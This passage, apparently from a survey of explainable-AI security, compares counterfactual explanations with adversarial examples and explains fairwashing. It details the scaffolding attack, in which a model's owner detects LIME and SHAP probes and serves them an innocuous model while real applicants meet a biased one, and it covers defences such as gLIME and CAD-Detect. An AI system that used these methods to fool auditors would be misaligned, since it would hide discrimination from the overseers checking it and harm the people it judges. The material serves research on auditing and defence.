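If s is 0 and λ shrinks towards 0, this becomes −f(x)·w/‖w‖², which is DeepFool's formula. With λ = 1, the payment at (2, 1) moves by about (−0.115, −0.154) and its score falls to 0.04, so the filter still flags it. With λ = 0.01, the score falls to 0.0004 and the payment lands almost exactly at (1.88, 0.84), the point where DeepFool reaches the boundary.

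The match depends on all of these assumptions. A cautious bank might aim its advice at a score of −1, which corresponds to a 73% probability that the payment is legitimate. The method would then recommend (1.76, 0.68), which is twice as far from the original payment as DeepFool's point. As λ approaches 0, the distance between the two solutions approaches |s|/‖w‖, which is 0.2 here. If the target is on the decision boundary but the method uses L1 distance, the counterfactual is (2, 0.75), which is 0.15 from DeepFool's point.

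Pawelczyk and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the distance between the two solutions for any λ and s, but it can be very loose. For the thief with s = 0 and λ = 1, the bound is 4.8 and the actual distance is about 0.008. As λ shrinks, the bound grows without limit while the two solutions converge. No bound failed in their tests, but this adds little evidence because the proof already guarantees the bounds for linear models.

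The more informative test ranked the features by how each method changed them, then measured the correlation between two methods' rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The test used two datasets, COMPAS, with about 10,000 defendants, and Adult, with census records of 48,842 people. For each dataset, the methods changed unfavourable predictions into favourable ones on a logistic regression and a small neural network. Besides DeepFool, the test included Carlini and Wagner's attack, which minimises distance plus a penalty for failing to change the class. It also compared C-CHVAE, which produces counterfactuals, with NAE, which produces attacks. Both search the compressed space of a generative model so that their results resemble real data.

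| Counterfactual method | Attack | COMPAS, regression | COMPAS, network | Adult, regression | Adult, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | DeepFool | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Wachter and colleagues | Carlini and Wagner | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Wachter and colleagues | NAE | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| C-CHVAE | DeepFool | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| C-CHVAE | NAE | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

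Each counterfactual method resembles the attack that searches in the same way more than it resembles the attack paired with the other counterfactual method. Some of this agreement comes from the study's design, because every method used L2 distance, every feature was free to change, and C-CHVAE and NAE shared one generative model. These choices make the comparison fair, but they also remove the preferences and constraints that usually distinguish advice from attacks. The correlations with DeepFool for logistic regression are surprisingly low, since both formulas move the input along w and the correlation should be exactly 1. The shortfall probably comes from the optimiser used for the counterfactuals, which scales each feature's steps separately.

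The experiment is strong evidence that the algorithms produce similar changes. However, it did not check the true classes of the altered records, so it does not show how many were misclassified, and Freiesleben's definition depends on misclassification.

### Paying off a debt or relabelling an expense

When a refused applicant follows a counterfactual, the bank's model receives only a changed record, which may or may not reflect a change in the applicant's finances. An applicant who pays off a debt may become more likely to repay the new loan, so the true class can change along with the prediction, whereas one who relabels a holiday as a business expense changes only the prediction. Research on strategic classification, which studies how people adapt to a decision rule, calls the first improvement and the second gaming.

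Freiesleben gives a similar pair of examples. A bank explains that an applicant would have been accepted with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan. Another applicant gets the loan by claiming two more pets than she has, which she probably does not have to prove. She could also game the system without lying if she really bought two pets, since her form would then be accurate but she would be no more able to repay the loan.

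The same advice can lead to real improvement or to gaming the model. An applicant can satisfy "one fewer outstanding loan" by repaying the loan, leaving it off the form, or borrowing from a relative to clear it. All three count as the same change in the counterfactual's distance formula, but their real costs differ greatly. An applicant who weighs only the cost and the chance of approval will prefer the cheapest action that the bank cannot detect. Restricting advice to features that cause repayment and that the bank can verify would make improvement more likely, although the bank might still miss the relative's loan.

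An applicant can also make a real improvement that is too small to make repayment likely. Suppose applicants with debts below €10,000 reliably repay, but the bank's model approves anyone with debts below €12,000. An applicant who owes €13,000 and pays off €1,500 gets the loan but is still likely to default. Freiesleben wants a definition that does not depend on intentions, so the new record counts as an adversarial example if it is close enough to the original. Yet the applicant followed the bank's advice and told the truth, and the error is in the model's decision boundary.

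The true class is also hard to establish in lending. Browne and Swift argue that a loan decision creates a social fact and has no independent truth to check it against. If the class means "will repay", there is a truth, but the bank never observes whether the people it refuses would have repaid. People also can't change their circumstances as quickly as an algorithm changes a row of data. In Freiesleben's example, an applicant takes five years to raise their salary and clear a loan, and by then the bank might refuse them for being older or might be using a different model.

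### Counterfactuals as a tool for evasion

A thief gains more from a counterfactual than from most attributions. SHAP pointed to the size of the payment, but the counterfactual under L1 distance names the merchant, says how far to go, and comes with the filter's answer already checked. One explanation replaces the whole sequence of label-only queries. (A thief who collects many such explanations can also use them to copy the model.)

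Methods that make advice practical for customers help the thief further, because they recommend only records that could exist. In the earlier example, where x1 and x2 could take only certain values, such a method would recommend (1.6, 1), the nearest valid payment that gets through. The thief would then not have to find such a payment, which is the hardest part of the attack.

Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) selected 75 studies from more than 300 papers for *SoK*, a survey of explanations in computer security. They divide the people who use explanations into model designers, model users and adversaries. Model users and adversaries handle explanations in much the same way but with opposite aims, so a tool cannot easily serve one group and exclude the other.

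Some attacks on tabular data already combine counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples. Freiesleben reports that Ballet and colleagues altered features that experts consider irrelevant in 2019, so that a human reviewer would be less likely to notice the changes. Cartella and colleagues extended this method to fraud detection in 2021, adding constraints to keep the altered records realistic but still fraudulent. Hashemi and Fathi searched for realistic, misclassified counterfactuals to expose a model's weaknesses. These researchers constructed the altered records themselves, unlike an outsider who obtains one from a bank's explanation service.

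An outsider doesn't have to follow the advice in full. In *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations*, Zhou (2023) studies people who make only part of the recommended change, reapply, and ask for new advice if refused. They may be unable to do more, or they may gamble that a raise of $800 a month will be enough when the advice was $1,000. If the bank recommends (1.76, 0.68), a thief who makes half the change reaches (1.88, 0.84), and the payment goes through.

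Zhou proves that stopping partway through a recommended change never raises the total effort if the method always returns the change that takes the least effort to reach a given level of confidence. Other methods can give new advice that undoes earlier progress, or even send a person back and forth indefinitely. Tests with three algorithms on two financial datasets, in 24 set-ups, confirmed that the effect varies widely between methods. Such bad advice is expensive for an applicant who has to earn more or repay a debt at each step, but a thief who only edits the next test payment loses little more than another query.

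## How did Lakkaraju and Bastani mislead users with accurate explanations?

Lakkaraju and Bastani's attacker only chooses which accurate explanation people see, without altering the input or the classifier. In their experiment, the explanation doesn't mention race or gender, although the model's assessments of defendants depend partly on both.

These global explanations describe the whole classifier instead of one prediction. Each is a simple model E, such as a short set of rules, that imitates the hidden model B. The error L(E, B) is the share of real inputs on which the two give different answers, and the fidelity is 1 − L(E, B). An explanation can therefore have high fidelity and still give the wrong reasons for the model's decisions.

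### Desired and prohibited features

Lakkaraju and Bastani assume that people judge a model mainly by the features it uses. A user expects to see desired features in the explanation, expects prohibited features to be absent, and is indifferent to the rest. In a bail decision, a defendant's prior record might be desired and race prohibited. An acceptable explanation includes the desired features and omits the prohibited ones.

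Lakkaraju and Bastani predict when an explanation will mislead people about whether to trust a model by imagining a user who trusts any model whose explanation is acceptable and meets a minimum fidelity. They call an explanation "potentially misleading" if it would fool this user. Their theorems are about the imagined user, so they needed an experiment to find out whether real people react the same way.

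### Perfect fidelity with the wrong feature

Their first theorem states that a potentially misleading explanation can have perfect fidelity. The proof is an example with two features, a desired feature x1 and a prohibited feature x2, which are always equal in the data. The model and the explanation are

B(x1, x2) = 1 if x2 ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise;

E(x1, x2) = 1 if x1 ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

The model B uses only the prohibited feature, while the explanation E mentions only the desired one. Since x1 = x2 for every real input, B and E always agree on real data, so L(E, B) = 0 and no test on such data, however large, would reveal the difference.

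A test on artificial data could reveal that the explanation differs from the model. At (0.1, −0.1), the explanation gives 1 and the model gives 0. This input is off-distribution because its two features differ, and it lies only 0.1 from the model's decision boundary, the line x2 = 0. The proof doesn't use such points, but they show where the explanation is wrong. For a real input (t, t) with t positive, lowering x2 by slightly more than t changes the model's output but not the explanation's, and no smaller change makes the two outputs differ. The closer a real input is to the boundary, the smaller the off-distribution change needed to make them differ.

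*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) uses the same example to show that an explanation's fidelity depends on the data. If x1 and x2 became independent, and each was equally likely to be positive or negative, the explanation would agree with the model on only half of the inputs.

### When the other features can stand in for race

Real features are rarely perfectly correlated, so the second theorem allows for some error. Suppose that B uses a prohibited feature, and let B₊ be the acceptable model that best imitates it. B₊ may be as complicated as necessary. The theorem uses two quantities:

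- ε_R = L(B₊, B) is the error that comes from doing without the prohibited feature. It is small when the other features contain the same information, as a postcode may do for race.
- ε_A = L(E₊, B₊) − L(E′, B₊) is the extra error that comes from requiring an acceptable explanation. E₊ is the best acceptable explanation of B₊, and E′ is the best explanation of any kind.

If E is the best explanation of the original model, then

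L(E₊, B) ≤ L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A.

When the right-hand side is no larger than the error the user will tolerate, E₊ is potentially misleading. (The published definition of ε_A subtracts in the opposite order, but the proof works only with the order used here.) The bound includes ε_R twice because the proof goes from explanations of B to explanations of B₊ and back. For example, if the best explanation has an error of 1%, ε_R is 2% and ε_A is 1%, an acceptable explanation exists with an error of at most 6%. It would fool a user who accepts 94% fidelity.

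Fidelity can also stay high when the prohibited feature changes few decisions. If race alters the outcome for 1% of defendants, an explanation that ignores race can still agree with the model on the other 99%.

### Rules that omit race and gender

To find such explanations, Lakkaraju and Bastani altered MUSE, a method that learns two-level rules. An outer condition picks out a group, such as people charged with a felony, and inner rules give the decision for members of that group. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier version of the method. It starts with a large pool of candidate conditions, such as "age at least 50". From these it selects a small, readable set of rules that agrees with the model and covers most of the data.

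Lakkaraju and Bastani made two changes. They removed every condition that mentions a prohibited feature from the pool, and they added a reward for including desired features. The altered method looks for the set of rules R that maximises

λ1·f1(R) + … + λ5·f5(R) + λ6·(number of desired features that appear in R).

The terms f1 to f5 measure fidelity, coverage and readability, and the λs set their relative importance. Finding the best set of rules would take too long, so the method gradually improves a set by adding, removing and swapping rules. A desired feature earns the full reward if it appears in just one rule, even one that affects few people. The method needs only the hidden model's outputs, not its parameters.

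### The bail study

Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students who were at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions. From a list of 37 features, the students marked those a model should use and those it should ignore. The features came from the records of about 32,000 defendants whom US state courts had released on bail. The students' top choices were race and gender to ignore, and previous jail terms and previous failures to appear in court to use.

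The researchers then built a model that instead used race and gender and ignored both parts of the prior record. It predicted with 83.28% accuracy whether a defendant would flee or commit a new crime. One of its rules labelled African American men who did not pay rent as risky. Because the model was itself a short set of rules, some participants could read and judge it directly, which gave the researchers a baseline.

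In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of three explanations, chosen at random. They learned its fidelity and read a warning that it showed correlations, not causes. They then said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Race and gender | The two prior-record features | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
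| The model itself | included | omitted | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation | omitted | omitted | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation | omitted | included | 98.2% | 88% |

Judging by the percentages, each group probably had about ten people, with, for example, 1 of 11 for the model itself and 8 of 9 for the last explanation. Even in groups this small, the effect of hiding race and gender was far too large to be due to chance. The participants' written reasons also focused on those two features. But the difference between 70% and 88% is only one or two answers. If both explanations were equally persuasive, a gap that large in the same direction would occur about a third of the time. The study therefore shows that omitting prohibited features misled people, but not that adding desired ones misled them further.

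The attack was probably easier because the researchers built the model and its explanations with the same method, which let the explanations imitate the model closely. When Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani used MUSE to explain a neural network trained on similar bail data, the explanation's fidelity was only 75%. An attacker with a real neural network might have to show users a much lower fidelity. The study doesn't report how often race or gender changed the model's decisions. The participants had already been asked which features a model should ignore, so they may have looked for race and gender more than a judge would.

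### The supplier's choice

Whoever supplies an explanation can often mislead people without a special algorithm. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, had already described a company that shows an auditor a readable substitute for its model, chosen because it looks fairer. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), a follow-up using census and criminal justice data, found that substitutes could be at least 50% less unfair than the original models with little loss of fidelity. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, distinguish manipulating only the explanation in this way from attacking the model or its data.

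*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to explanations of single decisions. A hospital and the company that builds its diagnostic software both want explanations that expose mistakes, but a bank and an applicant it has refused have opposing interests. The bank also chooses the explanation method, its settings, the exact model and the data used for comparison. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, the researchers found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each model.

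SHAP's explanation of the fraud filter's score depends on which payments the bank uses for comparison. If the bank compares the payment at (2, 1) with payments that average (2, 0.5), size contributes 3 × (2 − 2) = 0 and the merchant contributes 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2. If the comparison payments average (1, 1), size contributes 3 and the merchant contributes nothing. In both cases, the contributions plus the comparison payments' average score equal the payment's score of 1, so the bank can blame either feature without stating anything false.

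Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so nobody can prove that the supplier chose the wrong explanation. This conclusion is too broad, because whether a decision changes when only race changes has a definite answer, even if the share of the decision due to race does not. But finding that answer requires testing the model, as they recommend. An examiner who can query the model should ignore the supplied explanations and test it for discrimination directly.

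In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) define the abuse more precisely. A supplier cherry-picks if it reports an explanation that is not the best available by its own stated standard. In their example, a lender says it prefers explanations that change the fewest features. It tells a rejected woman that she needed €10,000 more income and two more years of work, but doesn't mention that she would have been accepted if she were a man.

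An auditor may miss this even with the lender's full code. In one test on census data, the supplier claimed to minimise the number of changed features but secretly avoided changes to sex, relationship and marital status. The first ten explanations looked consistent with the claim, but eight of the first 100 were worse than an available alternative. The supplier could also look at all the candidate explanations before announcing a standard that favours the one it wants to show.

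### Later experiments on misplaced trust

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) is the closest successor to the bail study. The researchers used a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam, the US licensing exam for lawyers, and that everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate, less than the 94.8% achieved by predicting that everyone would pass. They showed 83 people eight of the model's decisions with different amounts of true but unhelpful information, such as the model's accuracy and charts of the candidate's grades.

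Participants who saw the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, against 69.5% for the others. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for those who saw the least. Of the 28 people who saw the least information, 12 noticed a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out the model's rule. Perceived fairness differed significantly for race, but not for gender, bias in general or ethics. Still, the experiment supports the bail study's main finding, with larger groups and no false statements about the model.

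Other experiments test a different kind of deception, in which the explanations support wrong answers. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) asked 205 people to each rate their trust in 40 AI answers from 1 to 7. The questions came from a standard exam set covering subjects from medicine to law. Ten answers were correct and came with valid explanations. The other 30 were wrong, and a language model had written persuasive arguments for them, varying the reasoning, evidence, tone and layout.

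Participants said they based about 65% of their ratings mainly on the explanation. In those cases, wrong answers scored 4.53 on average and correct ones 4.59, a difference that was not statistically significant. When people relied on their own knowledge, the scores were 4.47 and 5.76. They also rated wrong answers lower on easy questions, at 3.69 compared with 4.98 for correct ones. On hard questions, they trusted the wrong answers slightly more.

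The nearly equal scores of 4.53 and 4.59 exclude the people best able to spot a mistake. Across all ratings, correct answers scored about 0.37 points higher than wrong ones. The experiment also had no group that saw wrong answers without explanations, so it cannot separate the effect of persuasion from the difficulty of the questions. Fan and colleagues note that their participants were not trained professionals making decisions with real consequences.

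*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) did include such a comparison. In its study of 1,192 people, false AI verdicts on news headlines changed beliefs more when they came with explanations. Explanations that did not logically support the verdict were less convincing. Noticing faulty logic would not protect users from the explanations in the bail study, because those rules do predict the model's decisions.

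### Interactive and causal explanations

Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest letting users ask their own questions. A judge could ask MUSE how the model treats defendants of different races, and it would return separate rules for each group. They tried this with the six students who had not taken part in the main experiment, and only one (16.7%) trusted the model. That is close to the 9.1% baseline, but with six people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to 64%. All six had taken part in the earlier survey, so they had already thought about which features a model should ignore. The method also depends on the supplier, who can prevent MUSE from answering questions about race by removing it from the pool of conditions.

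Making explanations interactive does not by itself make people more critical. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 306 people who judged loan applications with AI advice. Some had a dashboard with SHAP values, counterfactuals and a tool for testing altered applications, and others could ask questions in a chat. Both groups relied too much on the AI, and a chat powered by a language model made this worse. However, the participants were judging individual applicants, not looking for a hidden bias in the model.

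Showing people the argument against an answer may help more. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people difficult science and mathematics problems with AI answers, half of them wrong. Participants accepted about 53% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 58% when they saw an argument for the answer, and 47% when they saw arguments for and against it. With only 25 people in each group, these differences are suggestive at best. A dishonest supplier would have little reason to provide the opposing argument.

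The other reply is to ask for causal explanations, which describe how the model's output changes when only one feature changes. In the two-feature example, changing x1 alone never changes the output, so a causal explanation could not give x1 as the reason. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani developed a related method called ROPE, which looks for explanations that stay accurate after the worst small change to a few features. It would penalise the misleading explanation for disagreeing with the model at points like (0.1, −0.1). In tests on people from a different state, school district or county, ROPE's explanations lost 0% to 7% of their fidelity, while those from MUSE lost 21% to 23%.

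An auditor who can query the model could make the same kind of check without trusting the supplier's explanation, by changing a defendant's recorded race and seeing whether the decision changes. But the altered records may not resemble any real defendant's, and the test fails if the owner has made the model behave differently on artificial inputs, as Slack and colleagues did.

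## How did Slack and colleagues hide a biased model from LIME and SHAP?

LIME and SHAP explain a classifier's prediction by running the classifier on altered copies of a real input, here called probes. In 2020 Slack and colleagues showed that a model's owner can distinguish most probes from real records and have the model treat the two differently. A lender could then refuse every woman who applies while LIME attributes the refusals to some harmless feature.

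The owner needs only the biased classifier and a sample of real records, and doesn't have to tamper with the explanation software.

### Two models behind one interface

The scaffolding attack combines the biased classifier f with an innocuous one, ψ:

e(x) = f(x) if x comes from the real data, and ψ(x) otherwise.

The owner can't check the first condition exactly, so the attack uses a detector. The owner alters copies of real records as LIME or SHAP would, labels the originals "real" and the copies "probe", and trains an ordinary classifier to tell them apart. Slack and colleagues used a random forest of 100 decision trees that vote on the label. They had reason to expect the task to be easy, because when they compressed a set of criminal records and their LIME-style copies to two dimensions, the copies were distributed very differently from the originals.

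Suppose a lender records an applicant's gender (1 for a woman), whether she applied by phone (1 for yes) and how many loans she already has. The biased model refuses all women and nobody else. The innocuous model refuses everyone who applied by phone. To explain one woman's refusal, LIME generates artificial applicants by redrawing gender and phone use and adding noise to the number of loans. The noise produces fractional values such as 2.4, so the lender's detector can recognize the artificial applicants just by checking whether the number of loans is whole.

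| Gender | Phone | Loans | Biased model alone | Wrapped model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 | refuse | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1.7 | refuse | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1.9 | approve | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 2.3 | approve | approve |

LIME fits a linear model to these answers, counting a refusal as 1. For the biased model alone, the best fit gives gender a weight of 1 and the other features 0. For the wrapped model, the phone call gets a weight of 1 and gender gets 0. The probes vary gender, as they should, but they don't reach the biased model. Real applicants do, because they all have a whole number of loans.

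SHAP is harder to mislead because its attributions must add up to the difference between the real prediction and the average one. Suppose the woman applied online. The biased model refuses her, so the real prediction is 1. If the detector catches every partly altered record, the innocuous model approves all of them, and the average prediction is 0. The refusal appears only when all three features have their real values, so SHAP gives each feature 1/3, and gender ties for first place instead of disappearing from the explanation.

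### Results on three datasets

Slack and colleagues tested the attack on data about 6,172 defendants from one Florida county (COMPAS), 1,994 US communities (Communities and Crime), and 1,000 loan applicants (German Credit). Each biased model used only one sensitive feature. For the first two datasets, the innocuous model used one or two invented features unrelated to race. For German Credit, it used a real feature, the loan rate as a percentage of income.

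The table shows how often the attack moved the sensitive feature out of first place in the explanation, measured on the 10% of each dataset held back for testing. The last column shows how often the wrapper built against SHAP gave the same answer as the biased model on real records.

| Dataset | Sensitive feature | LIME, one innocuous feature | SHAP, one | SHAP, two | Match with biased model (SHAP wrapper) |
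|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | race | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | gender | 91% | 85% | not tested | 80% |

For one COMPAS defendant, the attack changed LIME's weight for race from −0.42 to 0 and its weight for the invented feature from 0 to 0.42. Across the LIME tests with one innocuous feature, the sensitive feature ranked second or third only about as often as any other feature.

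When the attack used two invented features, the innocuous model predicted 1 if exactly one of them was 1, so neither was informative alone. LIME nearly always ranked these two features first and second. SHAP divided the credit among several features, so the sensitive feature ranked first more often.

Wrappers built against LIME matched the biased model on every real record, but those built against SHAP matched it on only 75% to 91%. The mismatches come from real records that the detector misclassifies as probes. On the first two datasets, the innocuous model's output was effectively random, so it would match the biased model half the time. A 25% mismatch therefore suggests that the detector misclassified about half of the real communities. At that rate, an owner who wants to discriminate loses much of the intended effect.

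The SHAP wrappers may differ from the biased model less often than this, however. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) rebuilt the attack in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* and found that the wrappers matched the biased model on 97% to 99% of communities. Their figures for COMPAS (91% to 93%) and German Credit (83%) were close to the originals.

A regulator might still wonder why a random number appears to decide who is high risk. The German Credit result is more realistic, because a lender could plausibly defend a decision based on the loan rate.

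### How good the detector has to be

The attack works only if the detector can separate probes from real records. Slack and colleagues trained detectors of varying quality on COMPAS and measured them by F1 score, which combines missed probes and false alarms into one number. A perfect detector scores 1. LIME kept ranking race first until the F1 score reached about 0.8, and then failed almost completely. SHAP began to fail gradually at about 0.45, and only a very accurate detector hid race from it completely.

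Changing the explainer's settings did little to stop the attack. The attack worked equally well when Slack and colleagues changed how quickly LIME's weights shrink with distance, or when SHAP summarised its background data with 5 or 15 typical records instead of the 10 that the attacker expected. Using zeros as SHAP's background data made it stronger.

Changing the explainer helped more. Wrappers built against LIME did not work against SHAP, while those built against SHAP had mixed success against LIME. A regulator can therefore make bias somewhat harder to hide by keeping its choice of explainer secret, though the model's owner could try training one detector on both kinds of probe.

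### Probes that look more like real data

One defence is to make probes that the detector can't recognise. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, compare the attack to the diesel cars whose software cut emissions only during official tests. They illustrate SHAP's weakness with house prices. SHAP hides the price of a large house by replacing it with prices from its background data. Many of those prices are low, and a large house at a very low price is probably a probe.

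Their versions of LIME and SHAP, called gLIME and gSHAP, draw probes from a generator trained to imitate the data, so that large houses mostly keep high prices. They tried three generators, based on a random forest, a network of bell-shaped functions and an autoencoder. They also let the attacker train the detector with the same generators, which is a much harder test than the original attack.

The forest and the bell-shaped functions made gLIME considerably more robust on COMPAS and German Credit, but not on Communities and Crime. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja attribute the weaker result to features that depend on each other, such as the population shares of different ethnic groups, which must add up to 100%. A generator that misses this kind of dependency produces communities that could not exist, and a detector can learn to spot them. The autoencoder made LIME less robust, probably because its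 settings were poor. gSHAP did best with the forest but was less robust than gLIME, because it still mixes real and generated values in one record.

An older method, IME, was already fairly robust without a new generator. Like SHAP, it estimates Shapley values, but it fills in the hidden features with values from actual records and averages the results over many such substitutions.

Better probes can change an explanation even when the model isn't built to deceive. On such models, gLIME's explanations differed considerably from LIME's, while gSHAP's hardly differed from SHAP's. The defence also needs good data, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to give inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models.

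They add that a few exposed decisions would be enough to arouse suspicion. This is reasonable for Shapley values, because an exact calculation assigns race a value of zero if the model ignores it. The argument is weaker for LIME, whose linear fit can give race some weight merely because race is correlated with a feature the model uses.

*Neighbourhood SHAP* takes its background values from records similar to the one it explains. In *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021), the attack affected this method less, on average over ten runs, than it affected ordinary Kernel SHAP. But if the similar records all share the applicant's race, replacing her race with theirs changes nothing, so race gets an attribution of zero even when the model openly uses race to discriminate. Carmichael and Scheirer also note that nobody had shown how Neighbourhood SHAP's explanations compare in quality with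 those of ordinary SHAP.

Other methods restrict the probes differently. A constrained version of LIME allows only alterations that satisfy rules written by an expert, and it works only on discrete data. Baniecki and Biecek also describe a version of SHAP that fills in missing features with "knockoffs", artificial values designed to preserve the statistical links between features.

### Answers that do not fit their surroundings

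Carmichael and Scheirer examine the model's answers without changing the probes. Their detector measures how surprising each answer is, given the model's answers for nearby real records. For example, a wrapped model may refuse all the real women in one region of the data but approve a probe that falls among them.

The auditor first collects real records and asks the model to classify them. For each new input, the detector finds its nearest neighbours among these records and computes

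score = d_other / (d_other + d_same),

where d_same is the typical distance to neighbours with the same answer and d_other is the typical distance to those with a different one. Suppose the wrapped model approves a probe whose refused neighbours are at distance 1 and whose approved neighbours are at distance 3. The score is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, which is suspicious. If the model had refused the probe, the score would have been 0.75.

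CAD-Detect uses these scores to judge the model as a whole. It compares the scores of held-back real records with those of the explainer's probes, using the areas under their cumulative curves. Since scores run from 0 to 1, the difference between the areas is roughly the average score for real records minus the average for probes. If this difference reaches a chosen threshold, the auditor concludes that the owner is using a wrapper.

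Carmichael and Scheirer tested this on the same three datasets, with these differences:

| Dataset | LIME, no wrapper | LIME, wrapper | SHAP, no wrapper | SHAP, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

With SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 catches every attack without a false alarm, but with LIME only thresholds between 0.11 and 0.12 do. LIME's probes are so unlike real data that even an unwrapped model gives odd outputs for some of them, and the unwrapped COMPAS model scored almost as high as the wrapped model for Communities and Crime. An auditor has to choose the threshold before knowing whether a model is wrapped, so the perfect result with LIME is weak evidence that the test would work on a fourth dataset. The tests also used very simple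 rules as models. An unwrapped model with a complicated decision boundary might give more unexpected outputs and set off false alarms.

To recover the true explanation, CAD-Defend discards probes that score below a cutoff, which the auditor sets at a low percentile of the scores for real records. It then draws new probes until it has enough and runs LIME or SHAP as usual. On COMPAS, this brought race back among the most important features.

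Carmichael and Scheirer also measured how well each explanation's feature ranking correlated with the features the model used. For LIME on COMPAS with two innocuous features, the correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.10 under attack and returned to 0.31 with CAD-Defend. For SHAP on German Credit, it fell from 0.24 to 0.12 under attack and rose to 0.27 with CAD-Defend. The correlations are low even without an attack because, when a model uses only one feature, the order of the others is random.

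The main burden is the number of queries. CAD-Detect's result stabilized after about 1,000 probes, far fewer than the millions needed to explain every test record. The neighbour scores remained almost as good when the auditor had only a tenth of the COMPAS data. CAD-Defend can require more queries, because even the probes it discards have to be queried first.

*Crushing the Evidence* (Kumar and Kasyap, 2027), which appeared online in 2026, reports getting past this kind of detection.

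### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

LIME withstands the attack when the detector is poor but fails abruptly as the detector improves, while SHAP starts to weaken earlier and declines slowly. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) tried to combine the strengths of both by multiplying each feature's LIME weight by its SHAP value. They first repeated the COMPAS experiment and got nearly identical results. The combined method's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined gradually.

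But Chauhan and colleagues did not build an attack against the combination itself. They reused detectors made for LIME or SHAP alone, and acknowledged that this prevents a fair comparison. They also did not test whether the products explain ordinary models well.

Multiplying LIME and SHAP values fails if the model's owner completely hides a feature's influence from either method. In the example from Slack and colleagues, the attack reduced LIME's weight for race to zero, so the product would be zero whatever the SHAP value. Chauhan and colleagues rejected averaging because it loses information when the two methods disagree strongly. An auditor could keep that information by reporting the two results side by side, since a wrapper built to defeat only one method should make them disagree.

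### Why a clean explanation proves little

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that no better explainer of this kind can solve the problem completely. They call a model's explanations fair if people who are alike in every relevant respect get the same distribution of explanations, regardless of group. They state that any method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs will give identical explanations for some pair of models, one fair in this sense and one unfair.

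Their proof generalizes the scaffolding attack. They start with an unfair model and build another that agrees with it on real data but copies a fair model on every input the explainer queries. The explainer receives the same answers as it would from the fair model, so it must produce the same explanations. They conclude that such methods can never certify that a model treats groups alike.

The conclusion is right about certificates, but the proof assumes that the owner can separate the explainer's queries from real use. If a query is an actual applicant's record, the copy can't both answer it fairly and discriminate against that applicant. An auditor can therefore still catch an unfair model by making the two kinds of input overlap, as better probes try to do. A clean explanation may mean only that the owner recognised the test, though a suspicious one is still evidence of a problem.

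Popoola and Sheppard raise another difficulty, which exists even if the model's owner is honest. The fairness of an explanation depends on what it would have been if the person had belonged to another group, but the data record each person in only one group. Changing only the recorded gender is a poor way to estimate this if gender also affects income or occupation. A proper estimate requires assumptions about what causes what.

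### Testing the decisions themselves

The simplest direct test compares how often each group gets the favourable decision. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, define the demographic parity gap as

d = P(favourable decision in group 1) − P(favourable decision in group 0).

Comparing a model's outputs between groups on real records reveals the bias without any feature attribution, because the scaffolding attack's wrapper sends real records to the biased model. For COMPAS, that model labels every African-American defendant high risk and everyone else low risk, so the gap between the two groups' high-risk rates is 1, the largest possible. The wrapper built against SHAP gives the opposite answer for 9% of defendants. If those defendants are spread evenly over both groups, the gap is still 0.91 − 0.09 = 0.82.

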